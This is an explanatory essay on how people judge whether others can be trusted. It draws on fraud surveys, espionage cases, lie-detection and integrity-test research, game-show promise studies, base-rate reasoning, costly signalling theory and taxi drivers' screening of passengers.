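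ACFE's figures come from 2,402 usable responses out of 10,276. It asked examiners to describe the single largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so small frauds are probably under-represented. Undiscovered frauds are missing altogether. The typical loss in all workplace fraud is likely to be lower than these medians.

Part of the difference in losses between ranks comes from how long the frauds lasted. The median was 8 months for employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. Executives also seem to have taken more each month. Dividing the median loss by the median duration gives a rough estimate of about $6,000 a month for employees and $21,000 for executives. Length of service probably affects losses in a similar way, since people who have stayed for ten years are more likely to hold senior posts and to know which transactions nobody checks.

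### Escalation from small breaches

Some betrayals begin with something too small for anyone to act on, then grow. One explanation is that people get used to their own dishonesty. David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues tested this in *The Slippery Slope* (2015), using experiments where people could cheat for money. The reward for cheating grew in steps for some participants, while others were suddenly offered the large reward. Those whose reward had grown in steps cheated more when it became large.

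In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett and colleagues had participants advise a partner on how much money a glass jar contained. In some rounds, participants earned more if the partner guessed too high. When lying benefited them, their exaggerations grew over the session. Brain scans showed that the response of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, weakened as the exaggerations grew, and larger drops were followed by larger increases in lying on the next decision.

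These experiments were short and the sums were small, so they are weak evidence about how someone comes to steal a pension fund. A weaker signal in the amygdala is also not a direct measure of guilt. People who cheated in early rounds without consequences may have decided they were unlikely to be caught, with no change in their conscience.

Another explanation is that an agent with a damaged reputation has less left to protect. Cabral and Hortaçsu report that an eBay seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5 per cent to shrinking by 8 per cent after the first negative comment. Later negative comments did much less harm and came faster. In the earlier version of their paper, laptop sellers received their first negative comment after an average of 93 sales with feedback, and their second after only 58 or 59 more.

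Cabral and Hortaçsu checked whether this happened because buyers complain more readily about a seller who already has a bad mark. Sellers were no more likely to retaliate against the first complaint than against later ones, so fear of retaliation probably wasn't silencing early critics in particular. The buyers who left first complaints were not unusually harsh. A student who compared pairs of comments without knowing their order thought the second was nastier in 51 per cent of cases, close to what chance would produce. Cabral and Hortaçsu conclude that the sellers themselves had changed.

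The two explanations call for different responses to a small breach. If people get used to dishonesty, the principal should object to the first breach, while the agent still finds it uncomfortable. But if agents behave worse because they have lost their good name, publicising a minor lapse could make a major one more likely, unless the agent can win that name back. An agent could even lose its good name without doing anything wrong. Some eBay buyers wrote warm praise but gave a negative rating by mistake, and the 41 sellers whose first negative was of this kind went from weekly growth of 14 per cent to a decline of 12 per cent.

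Unlike most warning signs, a small breach is visible. In ACFE's cases, roughly a tenth of the perpetrators had already faced discipline for fraud at the same organisation. It is unknown how many other employees were disciplined for fraud and never committed it again, so a first offence is a reason to look more closely at someone's work but doesn't show that worse will follow.

### A gain in power or independence

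A deputy who was careful with public money may become careless with it, or steal it, when he takes over the office. Power may have changed him, or he may always have been willing to take the money but never had the chance.

*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, reports experiments that assigned people power at random. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would be paid, and could increase their own earnings at the group's expense. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice did this more. People who had scored as more honest took less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

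Because chance decided who became powerful, the result can't be explained by greedy people seeking power. Power may have changed the leaders' characters, but leaders with more followers also had more to take, so they might have taken more even if their characters had stayed the same. Showing that power changed their characters would require removing it again and checking whether they still behaved worse than before they had it.

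Other evidence suggests that power brings out existing differences between people rather than corrupting everyone. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. People who felt powerful acted more selfishly if they cared little about being moral, and less selfishly if being moral was a central part of who they were. However, how people act when they feel powerful in a laboratory is weak evidence of how they would act when running a company.

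Senior people also face lighter consequences. In ACFE's cases, organisations dismissed 75 per cent of the employees who committed fraud but only 52 per cent of the owners and executives. They imposed no internal punishment on 12 per cent of the owners and executives, compared with 2 per cent of the employees. A promotion can therefore raise the temptation, slow detection and soften the penalty. Together, these changes are enough to make an opportunist who has behaved well for years betray trust, even if his character has not changed.

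On balance, the evidence that power leads people to take more for themselves is better than the evidence that it changes their character. Either way, an agent's good conduct as a subordinate is limited evidence of what he will do in charge. The principal can usually see when an agent is about to gain power or independence, because promotions, the retirement of a strict supervisor and the sale of shares that makes a founder rich are all announced in advance. Organisations gain independence too, for instance when they no longer need the backers to whom they made their early promises.

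### Spies who had passed vetting

Some people became spies years after the American government had investigated them and given them access to secrets. The Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has studied such cases for decades. One of its reports, Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 people.

Herbig found that many of the spies had more than one motive. Some wanted money, and others felt loyalty to another country, resented their employer or wanted to please a friend or lover. A few were looking for excitement or recognition. Money was the leading motive during much of the Cold War, and divided loyalties became more common after 1990. The PERSEREC studies also found that some of the spies had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death in the family, in the months before they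 began spying.

Aldrich Ames had worked for the Central Intelligence Agency for about two decades when he approached the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985. A divorce and a new relationship had left him in debt, and he asked for $50,000. He later said he had meant to trick the Soviets once, by selling them information he considered worthless. Within two months he had given them the names of the agency's most important Soviet sources, several of whom were later executed. His case combines urgent need for money, unusual opportunity, a comforting story about what he was doing, and rapid escalation.

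Vetting can also miss someone who decided to betray an organization before joining it. Ana Montes had agreed to help Cuban intelligence before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985 and became a leading analyst of Cuba there. She opposed American policy in Latin America and took no salary from the Cubans, so an investigator looking for debts or unexplained wealth would have found nothing.

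Ames's debts and divorce look like clear warnings only because we know what he did. Over the same decades, huge numbers of officials with access to secrets got divorced, fell into debt or quarrelled with their managers, and hardly any became spies. An agency that dismissed everyone in a personal crisis would lose many loyal people for each spy it removed. A crisis is very weak evidence that an official has betrayed anyone, but it is a good reason to offer him help and to check what he has access to.

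## Can untrustworthy people be spotted by manner, words or tests?

Most people put more faith in their own impression of a person than in facts about his debts or his marriage. American judges also tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" when deciding whether to believe him. Employers also use interviews, background checks and sometimes personality tests.

### Lie detection

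Freud thought nobody could keep a secret, because a person who controls his lips gives himself away with his fingertips. In 1969 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed a similar theory. They argued that liars learn to control their faces, because people watch each other's faces, but pay less attention to their legs and feet, where the lie is more likely to show.

People do little better than chance at telling whether a stranger is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people made such judgments. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute. Judges were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best group was right 73 per cent of the time and the worst 31 per cent, but much of that spread came from the small size of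 the groups.

Observers also tended to believe what they heard, accepting 61 per cent of the true statements and 53 per cent of the lies. Suppose that loyal advisers tell the truth about their commissions and opportunists lie. A loyal adviser is then 61/53, or 1.15, times as likely as an opportunist to seem honest. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation if the agent is loyal divided by its probability if he is an opportunist. If nine in ten advisers are loyal, the chance that the teacher's adviser is loyal rises from 90 per cent to 91 if he strikes her as honest, and falls to 88 if he strikes her as a liar.

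Bond and DePaulo's later analysis of individual scores, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, gives no clear evidence that some people are much better at spotting lies than others. The best individual was right about 75 per cent of the time, but with so many people taking part, somebody would have scored that well by guessing. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

People may fail to spot liars because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars and truth-tellers behave much alike. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond compared these explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011). They found that observers' intuitions matched the real differences between liars and truth-tellers quite well, but that these differences were small. Observers mostly disbelieved people who seemed incompetent or ambivalent. Eye contact had only a weak effect on whom they disbelieved,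 although people all over the world believe that liars avoid it and act nervous (Levine, 2018). In an earlier review, *Cues to Deception* (2003), Bella DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible cues and found that most had no clear connection with lying.

Bond and DePaulo suggest a reason. People imagine that liars are full of guilt and fear of exposure, but liars usually regard their lies as minor and justified, so they feel little guilt or anxiety. An honest person may be very anxious if a lot depends on being believed. In the experiments, people with a strong motive to be believed looked more deceptive. A loyal adviser who fears for his licence could therefore make a worse impression than an opportunist who is comfortable with what he does.

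These experiments mostly used strangers telling unimportant lies, and Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the two people already knew each other. The evidence doesn't show that a wife or a business partner of twenty years would be as bad at spotting lies. Better experiments are hard to design. UnHerd points out that researchers know who is lying when they have told people to lie, but then little is at stake, and that they usually can't be sure who lied when the stakes are high.

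Even a perfect lie detector would miss many betrayals. The embezzlers whom Cressey interviewed had taken their jobs in good faith. If their employers had asked before hiring them whether they planned to steal, they could truthfully have said no.

### Faces

People quickly judge whether a stranger's face looks trustworthy. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed in *First Impressions* (2006) that people who saw a photograph of a face for a tenth of a second rated the person's trustworthiness much as others did with no time limit. This agreement doesn't show that the ratings were accurate.

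*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (2022), a review by Yong Zhi Foo, Clare Sutherland and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. This means appearance accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences in trustworthiness between people. Accuracy was somewhat higher, at 0.27, when the review measured how well individual judges did, but the judges were better at spotting aggressiveness and sexual infidelity than dishonesty. Foo and colleagues doubted that such modest accuracy has much practical use.

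Relying on faces can also do serious harm. John Paul Wilson and Nicholas Rule (2015) had people rate photographs of convicted murderers in Florida without telling them who the men were. They rated the men on death row as less trustworthy than those serving life sentences. The same pattern appeared among men who had received these sentences and were later exonerated, so it can't be explained by guilt showing in the men's faces.

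### Promises for money

If the teacher asks her adviser whether he will put her interests first, he will say yes. His answer is *cheap talk*, a statement that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. An opportunist who gains by being trusted has good reason to give the same answer as a loyal agent, so in theory she learns nothing from it.

Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. An adviser who earns the same from two funds, for example, has no reason to mislead the teacher about which is safer. Cheap talk can also be informative when some people dislike lying enough to give up money to avoid it, because their promises are then some evidence of what they will do. However, *Beloofd is beloofd*, a Dutch article on communication and cooperation, points out that opportunists could try to imitate the way cooperative people talk.

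Television game shows are a good place to check, because the stakes are real and viewers see what the players did. *A Public Dilemma* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2006) studied 69 episodes of a Dutch show broadcast in 2002. Two finalists talked to each other and then secretly chose to share or grab the pot. If both shared, each got half. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything, so grabbing never paid less than sharing. The median pot was €1,683, more than a typical month's take-home pay. Of the players, 43 per cent shared.

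Players who volunteered an explicit promise to share were very likely to keep it. But players who promised only because the presenter asked were no more likely to share than players who promised nothing. One likely explanation is that anyone who refuses to answer such a question looks as if he won't share, so honest and dishonest players alike say yes.

The other finalist was no more likely to share with someone who had promised to share. He may still have believed the promise, since a player who cares only about money gains most by grabbing when he is sure the other will share. In a later study, *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Belot and colleagues asked people with nothing at stake to watch the show and guess what the players would do. On average, these observers rated the chance of sharing 7 percentage points higher for players who shared than for players who grabbed. They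 rightly put more trust in volunteered promises, and had some success in telling true answers to the presenter from false ones.

A British show, *Golden Balls*, ended with almost the same choice, called "split" or "steal", for stakes that averaged over $20,000, according to van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal*. Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, examined what the contestants said beforehand. They reasoned that a person who plans to steal but dislikes lying will choose words that he can later interpret as true. They therefore sorted statements by whether they were explicit and whether they came with a condition. These invented examples show the four types:

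| | No condition | With a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "I will split." | "I will split if you do." |
| Implicit | "I'm not a greedy person." | "If we trust each other, we both go home happy." |

Contestants whose statements were implicit or conditional were less likely to split than those who said outright that they would. Only "I will split" leaves no excuse for a contestant who then steals. *Deceptive Communication* gives the political example of Bill Clinton, who said of Monica Lewinsky that "there is no improper relationship". He was relying on the present tense, because the relationship had ended, and he later explained that he had not wanted to lie.

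Players on television also have a public reputation to protect, so promises may be less reliable in private. The evidence on whether larger sums reduce cooperation is mixed. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, found less cooperation on *Golden Balls* when more money was at stake. On the Dutch show, however, 44 per cent of players shared the larger pots and 41 per cent shared the smaller ones.

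The teacher could start with an open question, such as how her adviser is paid, and listen to what he volunteers. If he says that his firm "only recommends products it believes in", he has told her nothing about commissions. If she then asks him directly and he gives a false answer in writing, she can use that answer against him later, even if the question doesn't reveal his character.

### Why people keep promises

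Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg measured the effect of promises in private in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). One player, here called Ann, could walk away, which gave her and her partner, Bob, $5 each. If she trusted him, he could keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die. The roll gave Ann a five-in-six chance of $12 and otherwise nothing. If she got nothing, she couldn't tell whether Bob had betrayed her or the die had come up badly.

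When the players couldn't communicate, 44 per cent of the Bobs chose to roll, so trusting Bob was worth an average of $4.40 to Ann, less than the $5 she could get by walking away. When Bob could first send her a free written message that nobody could enforce, 67 per cent chose to roll, and trusting him was worth an average of $6.70, more than she could get by walking away. With messages, 74 per cent of the Anns trusted their partners, compared with 56 per cent without.

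Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt. Bob feels bad if he lets Ann down, and feels worse the more she was counting on him. Promising to roll raises her expectations, so disappointing her becomes more painful for him. But Bob might also keep a promise simply because he made it. Ederer and Stremitzer point out that a promise that never arrives could separate the two motives, because the person who made it may still feel bound, but nobody is expecting him to keep it.

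Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they don't want to disappoint the other person. The experiment switched some players' partners after the messages, so a player might face someone who had received a promise from somebody else and had equally high hopes. Players treated these new partners no better than partners who had received no promise, which suggests that their own word mattered more to them than the other person's hopes. The teacher should therefore be cautious if a salesman makes the promises but a colleague she has never met manages her money.

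Asking for a formal promise also seems to help. Researchers at the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) and their colleagues ran three experiments with more than 7,000 people and found that a non-binding promise to be honest reduced dishonesty by 25 per cent, according to NHH's *Imagine you could lie for $100*. Findings in this field need some care, because a journal retracted one well-known study after its mileage figures turned out to be fabricated. That study had reported that people stated their car mileage more honestly if they signed an honesty pledge at the top of an insurance form rather than the bottom.

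Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, studied people who break a promise to tell the truth. *Why do oaths work* (2025) describes the design. An informed player sees three cards and tells an investor how many have stars. The investor decides whether to invest, and wins if a card drawn at random has a star. The informed player profits whenever the investor invests, so he has a reason to exaggerate. If he claims three stars and a blank card is drawn, he has lied, but if he claims two, a blank card proves nothing. An oath greatly increased truth-telling, and those who broke it mostly told lies that a blank card could not expose. An oath may therefore leave the principal with fewer lies, but ones that are harder to prove.

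### Language before a betrayal

A betrayal between people who know each other usually follows months of ordinary conversation. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, looked for signs of betrayal in Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War. The players negotiate, mostly in private, then reveal their moves at once. The game has no dice, so winning without allies is hard, but an ally who attacks at the right moment may win alone.

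Niculae and colleagues collected 145,000 messages from 249 online games. They looked for pairs of players who had repeatedly supported each other's armies over at least three seasons, the game's unit of time, until one attacked the other. They matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar point in the game. They used only messages sent before the last friendly move, when the victim still trusted the betrayer.

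Players who later betrayed an ally wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships, and used fewer words about future plans, such as "next" or "thereafter", than their victims. They were also slightly more polite than their victims, though that difference could easily be chance. As the attack approached, betrayers became still more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite and made more plans and requests. In one exchange, Germany suggested a joint campaign, and Austria called it a perfect plan, thanked Germany as a brother and then invaded Germany.

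The statistical model that used these signs classified 57 per cent of the seasons correctly, compared with 52 per cent expected by chance. Niculae and colleagues also did better than chance at predicting when the attack would come, but with many false alarms.

Science News' *A few key signs betray betrayal* reports that the model outperformed the human players, who never saw the betrayal coming. This comparison is unfair to the players, because someone who expects an attack doesn't support the attacker, so the data contain only betrayals that surprised the victim. The victim's constant planning may also have caused the betrayal by annoying an ally who would otherwise have stayed loyal. Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, one of the researchers, compared the signs to body language, which may give someone a small advantage but shouldn't decide anything alone. A betrayer who had read the study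 could also fake the signs of loyalty by deliberately talking about future plans.

### Personality and integrity tests

Psychologists have found two traits, measured by questionnaire, that predict trustworthy behaviour fairly consistently. One is *guilt-proneness*, the tendency to expect to feel guilty about doing wrong. A typical question asks how uncomfortable you would feel about keeping extra change that a shop assistant gave you by mistake. In six studies for *Who Is Trustworthy?* (2018), Emma Levine, Bradford Bitterly and colleagues compared guilt-proneness with other personality measures and found that it best predicted trustworthy behaviour in economic games. People who scored high behaved better mainly when they felt responsible for what happened to the other person, and they weren't more generous in general.

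*Honesty-Humility* is one of the six traits in HEXACO, a widely used personality model. People who score high on it say they are sincere, fair, modest and not greedy. In *Who Lies?* (2018), Daniel Heck and colleagues reanalysed 16 studies in which 5,002 people could cheat for money without anyone being able to prove it. Each step up in Honesty-Humility nearly halved the odds of cheating, and no other broad trait improved the prediction.

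These results are stronger than any known for faces or nervous gestures. But unlike job applicants, the people in these studies usually had little reason to fake their answers. The sums were also small, and someone who won't cheat for $5 may cheat for $50,000.

Employers have used integrity tests for decades. Some include direct questions about theft and attitudes towards it, and others measure related traits such as reliability. In a large review, Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt (1993) estimated a correlation of 0.47 between the tests and harmful behaviour at work, which is high for a psychological test. But much of the evidence came from the companies that sold the tests.

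Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) applied stricter standards to the studies they included and found a correlation of 0.32 between test scores and bad behaviour. The figure depended heavily on how researchers had measured that behaviour. It was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct but only 0.15 when researchers used company records. Someone who admits to bad attitudes on a test will probably also admit to bad behaviour in a survey, so self-reports may exaggerate how well the tests work. Company records may understate it because they miss undiscovered misconduct. Ones and colleagues objected that the new review had left out too much good evidence, so the true figure is still in dispute.

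To see what 0.15 means, suppose that half of a company's staff misbehave at some point. About 42 per cent of those who scored in the better half on the test would misbehave, compared with 58 per cent of the others. Such a test could help a company that hires thousands of people, but it is little help in deciding whether to trust one particular person.

### When traitors are rare

Misbehaviour at work is common, but spying and large frauds are rare, which makes them much harder to test for. Some American agencies give their staff a polygraph, which records breathing, blood pressure and sweating during questioning. Aldrich Ames passed it in 1986 and 1991 while spying for Moscow, and Ana Montes passed it in 1994.

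The test's accuracy is uncertain. Many field studies count a confession as proof that the test was right, but UnHerd points out that examiners use a failed test to press the suspect to confess. A guilty person who passes is unlikely to face that pressure, so the test's mistakes tend to stay hidden.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, gives the example of an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. At an accuracy that the council considered optimistic, eight of the ten spies fail a polygraph test, but so do about 1,600 loyal employees, or 16 per cent of them. Only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If the agency makes the test harder to fail, so that only about 40 loyal employees do, it catches just two spies.

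The share of untrustworthy agents in the group being judged is called the *base rate*. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of untrustworthy agents who fail and *f* the share of loyal agents who fail, then the chance that someone who fails is untrustworthy is

*bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The same test gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Untrustworthy, out of 10,000 | Untrustworthy who fail | Loyal who fail | Chance that someone who fails is untrustworthy |
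|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 80 | 1,584 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,440 | 36% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |

Most laboratory studies of lying resemble the bottom row, because about half the statements in them are lies. A test that looks impressive in such a study could be nearly useless for finding spies.

A pass is only slightly more useful. It lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,200, so nearly all the reassurance comes from spies being rare to begin with. A pass could do harm if it led the agency to relax its other precautions.

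### Warning signs and background checks

For its 2026 report, ACFE asked fraud examiners whether the perpetrators in their cases had shown any of 20 behavioural warning signs, and 84 per cent had shown at least one. The most common were living beyond their means (39 per cent), financial difficulties (29 per cent) and an unusually close association with a supplier or customer (17 per cent). These figures cover only perpetrators, so they don't show how likely an employee with one of these signs is to be a thief.

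But here too, ACFE has no figure for honest employees. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 staff are committing fraud. About eight of the ten would show a warning sign. If 30 per cent of the honest staff also show one, that adds 297 people, and fewer than 3 per cent of the employees with a sign are guilty. If only 5 per cent of the honest staff show one, about 15 per cent of those with a sign are guilty. The share of honest staff with a sign could well be high, since the list includes divorce, complaints about pay and irritability. The examiners also described the signs after they knew who was guilty, when it is easy to remember an expensive car as suspicious.

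Some signs are probably more useful because they are linked to a particular kind of fraud. Examiners reported an unusually close association with a supplier or customer in 29 per cent of corruption cases, compared with 17 per cent of all cases. An employer who notices such an association can check the contracts involved without accusing anyone.

Background checks also seem to have done badly. In ACFE's cases, 64 per cent of the organisations had run a check before hiring the perpetrator, and 88 per cent of those checks found nothing. So about 56 per cent of all the perpetrators had passed a check, and 36 per cent had never faced one. Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of the fraudsters passed their checks, but that figure applies only to those who were checked.

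This does not show that the checks are useless, because ACFE's cases include only people who got the job. Employers presumably rejected many applicants whose checks revealed a problem, and those applicants never had the chance to steal from them. Measuring how well the checks work would require comparing fraud among employees who passed with fraud among similar employees hired despite a warning.

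A check also finds only what somebody recorded. Just 4 per cent of the cases involved someone with a previous fraud conviction. Organisations referred 54 per cent of the frauds to the police, down from 69 per cent in ACFE's 2008 report. Of the organisations that didn't refer a fraud, 35 per cent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, told Security Management that a fraudster whose employer doesn't report him can take a similar job elsewhere with nothing on his record.

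## Which signals of trustworthiness are hard to fake?

An opportunist can often be pleasant, make promises and pass a background check as easily as a loyal agent can. An act that only a loyal agent would find worth doing is better evidence. Economists call this a *costly signal*, an act that shows an agent's type because the wrong type would lose more than it gained by doing it.

### When a signal separates the types

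The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers can't tell able applicants from less able ones, but they can see how much education each has. An able worker is worth a wage of 2 and a less able one a wage of 1. The education teaches them nothing useful, and each year of it takes effort equivalent to ½ in wages for the able worker and 1 for the less able worker. Suppose employers pay the higher wage to anyone with a year and a half of education. The able worker would gain 1 in wages for effort worth 0.75, so he studies. The less able worker would need effort worth 1.5 for the same gain, so he doesn't. Any requirement between one and two years would separate the two groups.

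By the same reasoning, a signal of trustworthiness separates loyal agents from opportunists only if a loyal agent gains more from being trusted than he loses by sending the signal, while an opportunist loses more than he gains.

Using a signal to tell loyal agents from opportunists is harder than using one to tell workers apart in Spence's job market, where both kinds of worker gain the same amount from the higher wage. An opportunist often gains more from being trusted than a loyal agent does, because he means to exploit the trust. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to a loyal adviser, who will earn his fees, and 25 to an opportunist, who will earn the fees and steal some of the savings. If the signal costs both of them the same, the cost has to be below 10 to keep the loyal adviser and above 25 to deter the opportunist, which is impossible.

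| Cost to the loyal adviser | Cost to the opportunist | Who sends the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | both |
| 15 | 15 | only the opportunist |
| 30 | 30 | neither |
| 5 | 30 | only the loyal adviser |

The second row is the worst for the teacher because only opportunists pay at any price between 10 and 25. If she chooses an adviser by this signal, she is certain to choose an opportunist.

With these values, a signal has to cost the opportunist more than two and a half times what it costs the loyal adviser. An adviser could, for example, give the teacher the names of all his former clients and invite her to ring them. This takes a loyal adviser an afternoon. An opportunist who has cheated several of them could lose the rest of his business once they tell each other what happened. But an opportunist who hasn't cheated anyone yet loses little by making the offer.

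Other offers protect the teacher without revealing anything about the adviser's character. If an independent bank holds her money and only she can withdraw it, an opportunist can't steal it, but he may still want the job for the fees and so accept the arrangement just as a loyal adviser would. A bond that he forfeits if he cheats can have the same effect.

A loyal adviser sometimes gains more from being trusted than an opportunist does. If clients notice cheating within weeks, trust might be worth only 10 to the opportunist but 25 to the loyal adviser, who can expect decades of fees. Only the loyal adviser would then gain by spending 15 on a grand office. Expensive premises and advertising are therefore better evidence of trustworthiness in a trade where cheating is discovered quickly than in one where it can stay hidden for years.

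### From trusting a person to trusting a sign

In *Trust in Signs* (2001), the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta applied this theory to trust. People can't see honesty directly, so they infer it from things they can see, such as a steady look, a tweed jacket or a familiar signature. To decide whether to trust someone, they therefore have to decide whether to trust these signs.

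A mimic lacks a quality and deliberately displays a sign of it so that others will think he has it. Kind uncles smile because they are kind, so a wicked uncle can smile to seem kind. Hiding a bad sign is also mimicry, as when a robber covers a gang tattoo with a long sleeve.

Mimicry is a danger even when the principal has dealt with someone for years. The sociologist James Coleman retold the story of a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, and asked for £200,000 within half an hour to get a repaired ship released in Amsterdam. The manager arranged it during the call. A trainee asked how the manager could be sure who was calling, since a voice is easy to imitate. The shipowner's excellent record was a reason to lend only if he was really the caller.

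A sign of trustworthiness can be reliable even if honest people show it without effort, as long as a mimic would find it hard to fake. For example, a woman of 70 makes no effort to look 70, while a robber of 20 would find it very difficult.

### Taxi drivers in Belfast and New York

Taxi drivers have to judge many times a day whether a passenger can be trusted, and a mistake can kill them. Between 1990 and May 2002, attackers murdered at least 250 drivers of New York's livery cabs, which passengers usually order by phone. In Belfast, 17 drivers had died in attacks since 1972, most of them Catholics. In *Streetwise* (2005), Gambetta and Hamill studied how drivers in the two cities decide whom to pick up. They interviewed 45 taxi workers in Belfast and more than 60 drivers in New York, and rode along with some of them. They also talked to passengers, including ten who regularly ran off without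 paying and three who had robbed drivers.

The drivers had fairly consistent preferences, according to a review by the sociologist Guido Möllering (2006). The table lists most of them, though its right-hand column is partly inferred from the theory.

| Drivers preferred | Could a robber copy it? |
|---|---|
| Older people to younger ones | Hardly |
| Women to men | Hardly, but he could send a female accomplice |
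| People they knew to strangers | Hardly, if the driver can see the face |
| Callers to people hailing in the street | Yes, with a false name, though the call may leave a trace |
| Their own religion (in Belfast) | Partly, until the driver asks about local places |
| Wealthier people to poorer ones | Yes, with the right clothes |
| Calm, friendly and candid people | Yes, with some acting |

Drivers also preferred white passengers to black ones and single passengers to groups. The Times Literary Supplement's *Entry Points*, another review of the book, reports that drivers usually needed at least two or three bad signs before refusing someone. Some signs depended on the place and time. In Belfast, being sober on a Saturday night was suspicious, and in New York, teenage girls were among the passengers drivers dreaded most.

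Even the better signs sometimes failed. In December 2000, a bogus call lured the Belfast driver Trevor Kell to his death. Most signs of this kind only improve the odds. Suppose every harmless passenger shows a certain sign and one robber in five copies it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. If half of all passengers are harmless, one who shows the sign has an 83 per cent chance of being harmless. A second sign of the same quality would raise that to 96 per cent, but only if robbers who copy one sign are no more likely than other robbers to copy the other. They probably are more likely to, since a robber who buys a good suit to look harmless will probably think about his shoes too.

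When drivers screen passengers by these signs, they turn away some honest people who have the wrong ones. Lawrence Otis Graham, a black American writer, used to buy the *Wall Street Journal* and wave it at taxis to make them stop. It was weak evidence, since a robber could afford a newspaper too, but it might make a driver stop long enough to hear more. Others walk home. Drivers also have few chances to correct a false belief about a group, because they don't pick up the people who would prove them wrong. Many people in Northern Ireland, for instance, believed that Catholics had close-set eyes.

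The study gives better evidence of how drivers choose passengers than of whether they choose well. As the Times Literary Supplement points out, there was often no way to find out whether the people they refused were dangerous. Gambetta and Hamill say that interviews and observation can't properly test their theory. Möllering accepts that they showed the theory applies to the drivers' decisions, but thinks it misses something important. The signs were inconclusive, and drivers spoke of gut feelings and of trying not to think about the risks. For Möllering, trust begins when the signs can't settle the question and the driver accepts the passenger anyway. This reasonably describes how it feels to trust, but it doesn't help a driver decide which passenger to pick up.

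The number of mimics depends partly on how hard people look for them. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models the two together. Suppose, for example, that a check costs a taxi driver 50 pence of his time and always exposes a robber, who would otherwise take £100. Checking is worthwhile if more than one passenger in 200 is a robber. Above that share, drivers check everyone and robbers give up; below it, drivers stop checking and robbers return. The share of robbers therefore settles at about one in 200, however much they want the money. If a robbery cost the driver £1,000, it would settle at one in 2,000. In the general model, too, the rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on what the mimics want. A fraud that takes a little from each of a million people is therefore more attractive than robbing taxi drivers, because none of the victims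 has much reason to check.

### Cooperating without looking

If a friend asks exactly how much trouble a favor will be before agreeing to do it, both people may feel uncomfortable. *Cooperate without Looking* (2015), by Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak, offers an explanation. In its model, one player can look at how much he would gain by betraying the other before deciding whether to cooperate. The other player sees whether he looked and what he did, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

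Suppose the adviser earns $1,000 a year from the teacher and couldn't replace her if she left. If he values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, her business is worth $10,000 to him. Betraying her would usually bring him $4,000, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that it would bring him $20,000. He can find out which by asking the funds what they would pay him.

If he doesn't ask, betrayal is worth $5,600 to him on average, which is less than keeping faith is worth. If he asks, he will keep faith in ordinary years and betray her when the offer is $20,000. If good advice gains her $500 a year and a betrayal costs her $10,000, an adviser who asks will lose her $550 in an average year. She should therefore leave as soon as she sees him asking, even if he has never cheated her. He knows this, so he is better off not asking.

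This adviser is disloyal in that he would betray the teacher for $20,000 if he knew it was on offer. He avoids finding out because her trust is worth more to him than knowing about the offer. The arrangement also depends on her being able to see him look, but a real adviser can read a commission schedule at home. A firm that accepts no commissions comes closer to the model, because its advisers have no offers to look up. An adviser should still calculate, since the teacher wants him to study the funds carefully and ignore only what they would pay him.

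*Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand, 2016) tested whether people cooperate without calculating the cost in order to signal that they can be trusted. In the first experiment, participants chose whether to find out exactly what helping another person would cost them before deciding whether to help. They then played a trust game as the trustee. Every sender knew whether the trustee had helped, and some also knew whether the trustee had checked the cost first. The second experiment measured calculation by how long participants spent considering the cost.

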